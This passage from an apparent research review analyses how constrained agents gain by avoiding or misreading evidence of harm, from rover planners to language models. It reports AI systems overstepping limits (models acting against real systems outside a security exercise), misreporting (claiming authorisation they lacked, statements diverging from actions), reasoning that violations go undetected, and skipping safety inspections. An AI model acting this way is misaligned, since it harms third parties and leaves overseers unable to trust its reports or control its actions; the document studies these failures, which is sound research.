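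For robots, the usual argument for reapplying a limit is that they replan as they go. Zhitnikov and Indelman criticise three earlier planners that apply an averaged limit only at the start of each planning session. A robot using one of these planners will apply the limit again in its next session, so it will not act as its current plan assumes.

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, argue that people judge a system in use partly by the risk still ahead. When a robot reaches a narrow passage near people, its collision risk from that point on has to be acceptable, as well as its average risk over the whole journey. Their constraint limits the expected future cost after every history the system might reach, with a limit that depends on the current state. This makes it NP-hard to find even a roughly optimal policy that looks only at the current state, so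 an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They give an efficient method for policies that also use the history.

### Stochastic self-destruction

Ho and colleagues found the lottery winner's problem in constrained POMDPs. In a simplified version of their cave example, a rover must keep expected damage to at most 5. It can bypass the caves, for a reward of 10 and guaranteed damage of 5, or approach them, receive a reading and then choose a tunnel. Tunnel A has a reward of 12. Its expected damage is 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "clear" one, and the two readings are equally likely.

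If the limit is set only once, the best plan is to approach and take A whatever the reading, because the average damage is 5 and the reward is 12. In half of all runs, the rover reads "rocky", expects damage of 8, and drives in even though it could still choose an action that meets the limit. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction. Forbidding random choices does not prevent it, because always taking A involves no randomness.

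Replanning stops the rover at the tunnel mouth but creates another problem. The rover approaches the caves because it plans to take A after either reading. If it then reads "rocky" and replans with the limit of 5, it turns away from A. On average, it earns less than it would have from the bypass, which it rejected because of a plan it did not carry out.

Ho and colleagues respond with the recursively constrained POMDP, or RC-POMDP. It has the same states, actions, rewards and costs as a constrained POMDP, but a policy $\pi$ has to satisfy

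$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t\, V_C^\pi(b_t) \le \hat{c}$$

after every history $h_t$ of actions and observations that it might produce. $W(h_t)$ is the expected cost of the actions the agent has already taken, and the other term is the expected cost still to come. At the start $W$ is zero, so the formula gives the original limit, and any policy that satisfies the new constraint also satisfies the old one.

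The constraint gives the agent a cost allowance that it uses up as it acts. If the agent has an allowance of $d$ and takes an action with expected cost $C(b,a)$, its next allowance is $(d - C(b,a))/\gamma$. Each history has its own allowance, so a favorable observation in one run cannot offset an unfavorable one in another.

Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy satisfies the constraint, at least one best policy makes no random choices. A plan that is best at the start remains best later. They present the constraint as a compromise between averaging over all observations and forbidding every plan that might end in too much harm. They consider such a ban too cautious for an agent that cannot see the true state.

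### Results in the cave and tunnel environments

To test the constraint, Ho and colleagues wrote a planner called ARCS and compared it with CGCP, an existing planner that finds a nearly optimal policy under a limit set once. They also tested a version of CGCP that replans at every step. They counted a violation whenever the agent's allowance went negative during a run.

Besides the simplified cave, they used a larger environment called Tunnels, with a limit of 1. Its three tunnels end in rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and contain rocks with probability 0.8, 0.4 and 0. As the rover moves, it receives readings that become more accurate closer to the rocks.

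| Environment | Planner | Reward | Runs with a violation | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave, limit 5 | CGCP | 12.00 | 51% | 5.19 |
| | CGCP with replanning | 6.12 | 0% | 3.25 |
| | ARCS | 10.00 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Tunnels, limit 1 | CGCP | 1.61 | 50% | 1.01 |
| | CGCP with replanning | 1.22 | 31% | 0.68 |
| | ARCS | 1.03 | 0% | 0.44 |

In Tunnels, CGCP took the first tunnel about half the time, even after readings indicated that it was rocky. ARCS never took it and used its readings to choose between the other two. CGCP's violation rate was between 36 and 75 per cent in all six main benchmark settings, so the behaviour is not limited to Tunnels.

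Eliminating violations does not always reduce harm, however. In the simplified cave, ARCS eliminated violations and lost 2 units of reward, but it did about as much damage as CGCP because the bypass does 5 units of damage every time. In Tunnels, it gave up about a third of the reward and did less than half the damage.

### The two tunnels with a limit of 5

The recursive constraint can give an agent an incentive to avoid information. This follows from Ho and colleagues' definition, though they do not discuss it. An example is the original two tunnels, with rewards of 10 for A and 4 for B, and a limit of 5.

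With the sensor off, the expected cost of A is 5, which the constraint allows. The rover takes A every time, earns 10 and does expected damage of 5. With the sensor on, the expected cost of A is 2 after "clear" and 8 after "rocky", so the rover may take A only after "clear". Its expected reward is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7,$$

and its expected damage is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The rover would give up as much as 3 units of reward to keep the sensor off, and by doing so it would cause five times as much damage.

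The size and sign of the incentive depend on the limit:

| Limit, reapplied after each observation | Best reward, sensor off | Best reward, sensor on | Value of the sensor | True damage, sensor off | True damage, sensor on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 or more | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For a single decision like this one, limiting expected damage to 5 is the same as limiting the believed probability of rocks to 0.5, so the curvature rule for belief thresholds also explains the change of sign here.

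Random choices do not help the rover. If it entered A with probability 0.625 after a "rocky" reading, its expected cost before the random choice would be $0.625 \times 8 = 5$. But the constraint applies again once the rover has chosen A, when the expected cost is 8. Gan and Mandal count only costs still to come, and allow the agent to average over its own next random choice. Their model assumes that the agent always sees the true state, so it cannot avoid information, but a similar rule would allow the rover to randomize this way. The rover would then earn 8.875 with the sensor on and do damage of 3.5. It would still gain 1.125 by switching the sensor off.

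The incentive can be stronger if the reading arrives too late for the rover to act on it. Suppose the sensor sits at the mouth of A, and the rover cannot turn back once it gets there. A "rocky" reading would leave it with an expected cost of 8, so the constraint rules out going to A at all. The rover has to take B and earns 4. Without the sensor it could take A and earn 10, so the sensor is worth $-6$. This is a version of Haviv's problem, in which the limit applies to something the controller can no longer influence.

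### The same effect in the published environments

The results in Ho and colleagues also show signs of the effect. In the simplified cave, a rover that approached without receiving a reading could take A for a reward of 12 at an expected cost of 5, which satisfies the recursive constraint. Because approaching produces a reading, the rover is allowed to take A only half the time. Replanning CGCP, which approaches and then obeys the limit, earned 6.12. ARCS matched the reward and cost of the bypass, the only route without a reading. The reading therefore lowers the best attainable reward from 12 to 10, while expected damage stays at 5.

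The effect can be roughly estimated in Tunnels. With a limit too high to matter, CGCP earned 1.92 at a cost of 1.6, which fits a rover that always takes the first tunnel. That tunnel has rocks 80 per cent of the time, so crossing a rocky tunnel must cost about 2. The second tunnel has rocks 40 per cent of the time, so a rover with no readings would expect a cost of about 0.8 there, below the limit of 1. It could take the second tunnel every time and earn about 1.4, if the tunnels are about equally long. ARCS, which had the readings and had to keep its expected cost within the limit after each one, earned 1.03.

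These calculations show that a planner could have gained from having the option to avoid information. They do not show a planner avoiding information to escape the limit, because the bypass differs from the caves in its reward as well as in what the rover learns, and a rover in Tunnels cannot refuse a reading.

### What the repair achieves anyway

The recursive constraint is no worse than the limit it replaces, even if the rover can switch its sensor off. With a limit of 5 set once, the rover takes A on every trip, whether or not its sensor is on, and does damage of 5. Under the recursive constraint, a rover that controls its sensor earns the same reward and does the same damage. More generally, expected harm stays within $\hat{c}$ whatever the agent declines to observe, because the new constraint includes the original limit.

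If the sensor always runs, the constraint reduces damage from 5 to 1 and the reward from 10 to 7. Many robots are in this position because they cannot move safely without their cameras or range sensors. The constraint also stops an agent from driving on when it has good evidence that it is about to do harm. A limit on averages permits this by design, and a designer may reasonably want to rule it out even if that lowers the reward. The protection disappears when the agent decides whether to run the test that would produce the evidence.

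### Reports of harm already done

A per-observation constraint also needs a rule for harm that the agent learns it has already caused. In Ho and colleagues' formula, $W(h_t)$ assigns each past action a value based on the agent's belief when it took that action, so later evidence about the damage does not change that value.

Suppose the rover has no sensor, the limit is 10, and it has to pass through two caves in a row, each with the same choice of tunnels. Whether tunnel A is rocky in one cave is independent of whether it is rocky in the other. With no discounting, taking A both times has an expected cost of $5 + 5 = 10$, so the rover may take A twice and earn 20. Between the caves, an inspector can examine the wheels and report whether the first trip damaged them.

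Under the formula, $W$ stays at 5 whatever the inspector finds, so the rover may take A in the second cave either way and has no reason to avoid the inspection.

A designer might prefer to correct $W$ when the facts are in. A report of damage would then use up the whole allowance of 10, and the rover would have to take B in the second cave. A clean report would restore the full allowance, but the rover needs only 5 of it. Its expected reward with the inspection is

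$$10 + 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 10 = 17,$$

so it would give up as much as 3 units of reward to prevent the inspection. Expected damage would be 7.5 with the inspection and 10 without it. The uncorrected formula avoids this incentive, but it lets a rover that has certainly done damage of 10 take A again at an expected cost of 5 more.

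## Failing to infer harm from evidence already seen

An agent that cannot refuse an observation may still gain by drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the cave rover is subject to the belief threshold of 0.5, starts with a belief of 0.4, and has a sensor that always runs. A "rocky" reading raises its belief to 0.73, which closes tunnel A. If the rover could keep its belief at 0.5 or below through biased inference, it would earn as much and do as much damage as it would with the sensor off, but its observation log would have no gaps.

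### Why an ideal agent cannot choose its conclusion

Bayes' rule does not use the reward or the limit on harm. After a "rocky" reading, an ideal rover would earn more with a belief of 0.5, but it has no action that would give it that belief.

To reach 0.5, the rover would need a different model of its sensor. If it treated the sensor as right only 60 per cent of the time, its belief after "rocky" would be

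$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6} = 0.5.$$

The rover has followed Bayes' rule here, but with a false figure for the sensor.

Distrusting only the unwelcome readings has a side effect that an outsider can measure. Suppose the rover ignores every "rocky" reading and takes every "clear" one at face value. Its belief stays at 0.4 after "rocky" and falls to about 0.14 after "clear", so on average it is

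$$0.44 \times 0.4 + 0.56 \times 0.14 \approx 0.26.$$

An ideal agent's beliefs would average 0.4 after the reading, the same as before. A single reassuring conclusion is very weak evidence of bias, but if an agent's beliefs keep moving in the convenient direction over many cases, its inference is probably biased.

### Three ways for a real agent to conclude too little

Many agents do not explicitly apply Bayes' rule. They use a neural network to estimate the state from past observations, and training determines what the network estimates. The network can learn biased estimates if the designer trains it on a single objective that both scores its estimates and uses them to calculate the penalty for harm.

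For example, suppose the rover starts with a belief of 0.5, so that a "rocky" reading should produce an estimate of 0.8. The designer charges 1.2 for each unit of damage the network expects, plus 8 times the squared error of its estimate. If the network gives an honest estimate, the rover does best to take B and scores 4. If the network gives an estimate of $x$ and the rover takes A, the score is

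$$10 - 12x - 8(x - 0.8)^2.$$

This is highest, at 4.9, when $x = 0.05$. Training therefore favours an estimate of 0.05 and a rover that always takes A. If the charge depended on the actual damage, taking A after "rocky" would score at most 0.4 on average, and a false estimate would only lower the score.

A designer who cannot inspect the agent's internal estimate may ask the agent to report it and apply the limit to the report. The agent then chooses what to report, as it chooses its other actions. A rover could hold a belief of 0.73, report 0.5 and enter A. As with costs counted only when harm is detected, the limit applies to a record that the agent can influence. A rover that can misreport its belief has no reason to avoid its sensor, so its willingness to use the sensor would not reassure the designer.

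Reasoning also takes time, so an agent can have evidence without having worked out what it implies. Suppose the rover's camera has already stored a picture of tunnel A, and a free analysis would classify it as "rocky" or "clear" with 80 per cent accuracy. Running the analysis would affect the rover's belief just as a sensor reading would, so a belief threshold can give the rover a reason not to run it, but an expected-cost constraint cannot. An agent could also keep reasoning until it reached a conclusion that let it act, then stop, much as a rover can stop taking readings once it has permission.

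### Which agents would alter their own model

If a reward or a limit depends on an agent's beliefs, the agent might gain by changing the model that produces those beliefs. Researchers have mostly studied this problem for rewards, starting with agents that can falsify their own sensory inputs.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step for ideal observations and an average of $r$ without the box, and believes with probability $p$ that the box exists. Trying to use the box is worth at least $p$, and not using it is worth at most $rp + (1-p)$. The agent therefore tries to use the box once $p$ exceeds $1/(2-r)$, which is two-thirds when $r$ is 0.5.

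Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed basing the reward on the agent's model of the world instead of on what it observes. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about the dogs, so he has a reason to avoid delusions about them. In his proposal, the agent infers the most probable model $q$ from its history $h$ of actions and observations, then averages over the hidden events $z$ that could have produced that history:

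$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

The history includes the agent's own actions. If the agent switches the box on, its model can attribute the pleasant observations to the box.

Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples but no general proof. Before the agent has learned its model, the designer also has to describe what the agent should care about. If nothing in the learned model matches the description, the agent fails.

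*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines whether an agent with a belief-based reward would interfere with its own predictive model. The model forecasts future observations and summarises the past in a belief state, which a reward function turns into a number. If the model changes, the same belief state can mean something different. For example, one model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then encourage opposite behaviour under the two models.

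Agents that judge future events by their present model can be of two kinds. A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) expects its later actions to follow whatever model it has by then, so it may have a reason to preserve its present model and keep those actions serving its present aims. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though its later actions will follow its present model, so it has no reason to influence future models.

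Neither TI-considering nor TI-ignoring agents gain by making their models more optimistic. Suppose the rover could edit its sensor model to treat the sensor as 60 per cent accurate. Under its current model, entering A after a "rocky" reading would still mean entering with a belief of 0.73, which breaks the rule. A TI-considering rover would protect the model, because its later self, using the edited model, would enter A. A TI-ignoring rover would be indifferent to the edit. But a rover that applied the rule with whatever model it had at the time would make the edit and earn 10.

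A TI-considering rover might resist a designer who wanted to correct a faulty sensor model. A TI-ignoring rover would accept the correction but would also fail to protect its model from damage.

These results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. For a TI-ignoring agent, they also assume that it doesn't treat its future models as evidence about the world. Everitt and colleagues derive the results from causal diagrams. The agent can have a reason to influence the model only if a path leads from an action through the model to the reward, and even then it may not have one.

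The reward function also has to interpret the belief states correctly, or the agent may seek out states that the reward function misinterprets. And the belief states have to contain the relevant facts. Training a model only to predict observations does not reward it for representing a kind of harm that no observation would reveal.

The results also don't rule out two ways an agent could reach biased conclusions or fail to reach any. First, they concern the agent's influence on its model, not on what it observes, so a rover under a belief threshold could leave its model alone and still switch off its sensor. Second, they cover only what an agent would choose to do. When one objective trains a network both to estimate harm and to avoid the penalty for it, training lowers the estimate without the agent choosing to lower it.

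### Motivated reasoning after reinforcement learning

Language models write out reasoning before they answer, which lets researchers compare the models' conclusions with the evidence and rules they were given. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied motivated reasoning. They define it as reasoning towards a conclusion the reasoner already wants, by stressing the points in its favour and playing down the rest.

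The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, in five settings using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. In one setting, the model earned reward for complying with harmful requests from a set of 300. The other four settings used two sets of nearly 300 choices each. One set offered a safe or a risky option, and the other offered a smaller benefit now or a larger one later. For each set, the researchers trained one model to favour the first option and another to favour the second. In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the procedure moved it towards the best-scoring answer and away from the worst.

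They then tested the models on new questions, with a "constitution" in the prompt containing instructions to do the opposite of what training had rewarded. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers checked 50 scores from one setting and agreed exactly on 27 and to within one point on 46.

As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and engaged in more motivated reasoning in all five settings. A model trained to prefer safe options justified them under a constitution that called for risk, and a model trained to prefer risky options did the reverse. The effect therefore does not depend on a particular subject or on harmful content.

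The prompts may have strengthened the effect. In the four settings about choices, Howe and Carroll asked the models to state the correct answer before working through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. When they simply told the models to follow the constitution instead, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

The experiments also do not show a model learning to evade a constraint. The models saw the opposing constitution only during testing, so training never rewarded them for seeming to comply with it. More likely, the models had learned a habit, were then given an instruction against it, and produced reasoning that reconciled the two.

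*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) extends the finding to models that learned their rules in training. When further reinforcement learning taught these models to answer harmful requests, they still reasoned about the rules, but interpreted them too narrowly to cover the requests. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, often gave no justification in its reasoning.

Similar reasoning can appear without any training that rewards rule-breaking. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open models that had received extra training in reasoning, mostly on mathematics, science or code. On 313 harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers less than 5 per cent of the time before this training and 60 to 95 per cent of the time after it. In 20 to 60 per cent of the unsafe cases, the reasoning included an unsupported excuse, such as that someone asking how to steal card details might be a security professional.

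The retrained models could still recognise the harm. When asked to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they answered "unsafe" 95 to 99 per cent of the time. Yong and Bach also measured activity inside one model and found that signals associated with harmfulness weakened after it wrote an excuse. When they strengthened those signals, the model's answers became less harmful. This suggests that the excuses affected what the model did. But nothing in this training penalised the models for recognising harm, so biased inference can occur without an incentive from a constraint.

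### How Claude Mythos 5 read its evidence

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) analyses biased inference in much longer tasks. The company had told its models that they were doing security exercises in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they acted against real systems. An action's harm depended on whether its target was real, and the models received plenty of evidence about that.

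Anthropic tested how one model, Claude Mythos 5, interpreted this evidence by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from the run, without the surrounding context. It did the same with an unreleased research model, using the tool outputs from when that model was investigating whether the internet it could reach was real.

| Model | Outputs that separate copies judged real | Outputs the original run called real | Outputs the original run called simulated | Ambiguous or no view in the original run |
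|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% | 72% | 27% |
| Internal research model | 66% | 31% | 38% | 31% |

These gaps do not prove bias, because the separate copies lacked the original instructions. An ideal agent with good reason to expect a simulation would also doubt the first signs of a real system, but not for long if those signs were informative. If it starts out 99 per cent sure of a simulation, and each independent piece of evidence is three times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulation, then after five pieces it should put the probability of a real system at about 71 per cent. The Mythos 5 run lasted more than 1,800 actions. The best defence of the model's reading is that a near-perfect simulation would produce the same outputs as the internet, so those outputs would not be evidence either way.

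The model's answers to follow-up questions make this defence less convincing. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88 per cent shortly after the model committed to a harmful plan, then fell to about 15 per cent within 200 actions and later to nearly zero. It jumped to about 40 per cent late in the run, after the system replaced the earlier transcript with a summary for the second time. A summary contains no new evidence about the world, so something other than evidence must have affected the answers. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of cases when told that operators would not read the answer, compared with 13 per cent without that promise.

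Adding evidence to the transcript changed the model's statements more than its actions. Just before the model committed to its plan, extra signs of a real system raised the share of continuations with a statement that the target might be real from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent. The share with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent, whether the added evidence pointed to a real system or a simulation. Under a constraint that relied on the model's statements, reports would have been more accurate but behaviour would have changed little.

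Unambiguous evidence did change the model's behaviour. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22 per cent of trials it looked for a simulated alternative. An agent under a belief threshold would behave this way if it could interpret any remaining doubt in its own favour, but so would an agent that needed very strong evidence before changing a plan already under way.

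Momentum clearly had some effect. A reminder to use only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent when given three turns earlier.

A different model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly said that its target was a real company in 89 per cent of answers, but wrongly said that it had authorisation in 75 per cent. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, the model always conceded that it had none. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of continuations that touched the company's system from about 69 per cent to 23 per cent. Testing only whether the model recognised the company as real would have missed its error about authorisation.

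Each of these methods has weaknesses. A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model, and the wording of a question can change the answer. Edited transcripts may look artificial, and the model may simply continue its earlier harmful steps in them. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the results and trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates.

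Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity. In 19 per cent of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, one tool found signs that the model represented it as real. The tool can produce made-up explanations, so the company treats the result as weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state.

### The UK investigation and METR's review

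A later investigation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found similar problems in a separate incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed one run in a safe simulation and edited the summary the model worked from. They added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the model's target was a real person unconnected to the exercise. With about four added, the model said more often than not, when asked, that its plan would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the plan in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to proceed, it still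 continued in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models tested showed a gap between their statements and their actions. The result depends partly on the question. When the question was only whether the person was real, with no mention of harm, the gap was clear in three models.

The investigation also examined how the models justified their conclusions. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the owner of a software project was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who used such an assistant would be just as likely to have that file, so it was not evidence that the owner was an AI.

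Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested. Less capable models from the same company made fewer such errors, so lack of ability does not explain them. The pattern resembles the drift in belief that reveals a biased rover. The evidence would be stronger if it included cases where the person really was simulated, to see whether the errors ever favoured the opposite conclusion.

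Some of the failures involved no visible inference about harm. Explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which a model went ahead, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may have left the question of harm unexamined, like the rover with the stored picture, or considered it without writing anything down.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents in the September assessment, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. The UK institute is also sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings from either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, relied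 solely on the company's internal risk report from August, so it does not independently check the findings about the incidents.

### Whether a constraint caused the bias

In these incidents, biased inference could have helped the models, because they could continue their task if their targets were simulated or authorised and would have had to stop otherwise. But no one had given them a numerical limit on harm or a reward that depended on their stated beliefs. Järviniemi and colleagues think a drive to complete tasks probably biased the models' reasoning, but they call their evidence about causes relatively indirect.

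Anthropic searched its training records for a cause of the biased inference and found no single one. If reinforcement learning had rewarded the behaviour, it would probably have become more common during training. In Mythos 5's training, mild forms appeared in 3.4 per cent of episodes early on, 1.7 per cent midway and 2.0 per cent near the end. In four other models the rate fell or stayed roughly level. This is evidence against a direct reward for the behaviour, but it is not conclusive because it is unclear how the mild forms relate to the severe ones in the incidents.

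In 42 per cent of the biased episodes from Mythos 5's training, the model's excuse was that the tests would not check for a violation. A model that reasons this way has recognised the violation and expects it to go undetected, so the problem is closer to a penalty that applies only on detection than to a mistaken belief. The model argued away a safety concern in only about 0.1 per cent of the episodes.

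Training may also have led the models to strongly expect that they were in a simulation. Many of their training environments were simulations, so this was usually correct there. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the environment was simulated. This habit could carry over to the real internet even if the models had no incentive to misread the evidence.

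One training experiment suggests that pressure to finish a task contributes to biased reasoning. Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5 that shared the first part of their training. One version then trained on more environments designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. That version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, while the released version averaged about 4.1. But the extra training could have made the model more cautious in general, so the result does not isolate the effect of what the model stands to lose by recognising harm.

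A direct test would keep the evidence the same and vary only whether recognising harm forces the model to stop. The closest experiment gave the internal research model a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model used the command within four turns every time it was replayed from the point where its original target disappeared. It did so within ten turns in 40 per cent of trials when replayed from the point where it was considering whether the internet was real. The model often stopped when stopping carried no penalty, but the experiment did not measure whether the option also changed how it interpreted the evidence.

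## Whether language models decline to look for safety evidence

A language model may have to decide whether to obtain safety evidence by opening an audit, searching old records or running a test, as the cave rover decides whether to switch on its sensor. Tafveez's SAFE benchmark (Safety-Aware Fact-Seeking Evaluation) measures this choice in four models: GPT-5.5 and o3 from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic.

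### The SAFE benchmark

Each scenario puts the model in charge of launching an AI system. In the healthcare scenarios, it plays a clinical director responsible for deploying an emergency triage assistant. The other domains are financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity and drug discovery. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a delayed or cancelled launch earns 0. The model can inspect safety evidence first or launch immediately without it. If it inspects the evidence, it receives a finding and then chooses to halt, proceed, or launch with a partial fix.

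The 900 versions cover every combination of the five domains, three probabilities of an issue, four levels of severity, five penalties for inspecting and three ways of presenting the evidence. The mildest issue is a documentation error that affects nobody, and the most severe is a systematic bias against a protected group. Four of the penalties deduct 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. In the fifth, "extreme" condition, asking for the evidence triggers a mandatory review that may cancel the project.

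Each model faced every version five times. These are the inspection rates when the prompt offered a named report:

| Model | Overall | Negligible severity | High severity | 10% chance of an issue | 70% chance of an issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | nearly 100% | 60% | 74% |
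| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

Severity affected inspection much more than probability did. Larger deductions also reduced inspection, except for Opus 4.8, which inspected nearly every time regardless of the deduction. The extreme condition instead increased inspection. Three of the models almost always inspected, and o3 inspected more often too, even though they could lose the project by asking for the report. Tafveez suggests that mentioning a mandatory review may make inspection look like normal procedure.

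Tafveez changed one feature at a time in scenarios where a model had skipped the inspection, to find out what had decided each case. The model then inspected in 91 to 100 per cent of the selected cases when the deduction was removed, and in 79 to 100 per cent when the severity was raised. Raising the probability of an issue to 70 per cent changed 9 per cent of o3's decisions, 19 per cent of GPT-5.5's, 30 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's and 66 per cent of Opus 4.8's.

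The models that inspected most often were not the most likely to halt afterwards. Opus 4.8 halted in 53 per cent of the cases it inspected, compared with 71 per cent for o3 and 74 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. This is partly because Opus 4.8 also opened most of the reports on trivial issues, where launching was the right decision.

### When skipping pays

A model that skips an inspection may simply be saving points. To see when that is sensible, compare it with an agent that only maximises its score. Suppose that a system with an issue always fails after launch, and a system without one always succeeds. If an issue has probability $p$, skipping is worth

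$$100(1-p) - 150p = 100 - 250p.$$

An agent that inspects at a cost of $c$ can cancel the launch if it finds an issue. Inspecting is therefore worth $100(1-p) - c$, which is $150p - c$ more than skipping.

| Probability of an issue | Skip | Inspect for free | Inspect for 60 points | Best choice at 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 90 | 30 | Skip |
| 40% | 0 | 60 | 0 | Either |
| 70% | −75 | 30 | −30 | Inspect |

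This agent never skips an inspection that deducts no points. When inspecting deducts 60 points, it skips if the probability of an issue is below 40 per cent, and when inspecting deducts 30 points, it skips if the probability is below 20 per cent. Skipping is a rational way to save points here, since the agent would inspect if the deduction were smaller.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that rely on stored facts. A check is worthwhile exactly when it can change what the agent does next. In one test environment, a method based on this rule reduced the cost of checking by 33.9 per cent compared with a fixed policy, without making the agent hold back more often when it was safe to proceed.

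The principle also explains why severity matters. The prompts in SAFE do not state how likely an issue is to cause a failure. If that probability is $f$, launching with a known issue is worth $100 - 250f$, which is positive when $f$ is below 0.4. An agent that expects only minor trouble would launch regardless of the report's contents, so it has no reason to pay for the report. The rise in o3's inspection rate from 15 to 89 per cent as severity increased is consistent with this. Opus 4.8 inspected 85 per cent of the time when the possible issue was negligible, so it often paid for information it had no use for.

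Even the weak effect of an issue's probability on inspection rates may be partly rational. If only medium and high-severity issues cause failures, the score maximiser's inspection rate, averaged over the four deductions and all severities, would rise by about 25 percentage points as the probability of an issue went from 10 to 70 per cent. The largest rise among the models was 21 points.

### Separating the price from the consequences

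A model that skips free evidence cannot be doing so to save points. Tafveez therefore compared free inspection with inspection that deducted 60 points, using 50 scenarios. In some versions, a finding required no action. In others, the concern had to be addressed before launch, either with or without a warning that this might delay or cancel the project.

| Model | Free, no duty | 60 points, no duty | Free, duty with a warning |
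|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% | 40% |

When inspection was free and brought no duty, all four models inspected every time, as Good's theorem recommends.

The deduction of 60 points greatly reduced how often the models inspected. Much of this reduction could come from the models trying to save points. If the three probabilities were equally common, a score maximiser would inspect in a third to two-thirds of scenarios with serious issues. That comparison is rough because Tafveez chose some of the 50 scenarios for their low inspection rates in the main benchmark.

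When inspection was free, the duty to fix any problems found and the warning about the launch together reduced o3's inspection rate from 100 to 40 per cent and Sonnet 4.6's to 90 per cent. With the duty alone, the rates were 86 and 96 per cent, so most of o3's reluctance came from the threat to the launch.

When models lost 60 points for inspecting, adding a duty made two of them inspect more. GPT-5.5's inspection rate rose from 33 per cent to 55 per cent with the warning and 47 per cent without it. Opus 4.8's rose from 72 per cent to 96 per cent with the warning and 92 per cent without it. If the two models had been avoiding responsibility, their rates should have fallen.

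Tafveez concludes that the models mostly responded to the price of inspection and to threats to their payoff, and showed little strategic ignorance, which means avoiding knowledge because of the duties it brings. In the main benchmark, a classifier found no case in which a model gave strategic ignorance as its reason for skipping inspection.

### Whether o3 avoided information

This conclusion fits GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 well. However, o3 declined free evidence 60 per cent of the time when a finding could stop the launch, and always looked when it was allowed to ignore what it found. This result is harder to dismiss, because a threat to the payoff is what gives a constrained agent a reason to avoid information.

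A score maximiser would do the same in some scenarios. Suppose that any finding forces the agent to cancel. If issues always cause failures, the rule makes no difference, because the agent would cancel anyway, and free inspection still adds $150p$. But if issues often turn out to be harmless, the rule takes away the option of launching regardless. Inspecting then changes the expected score by

$$p\,(250f - 100),$$

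which is negative when $f$ is below 0.4. With a 40 per cent chance of an issue and a 20 per cent chance that an issue causes a failure, the agent loses 20 points on average by looking. The rover has the same problem when a "rocky" reading closes tunnel A.

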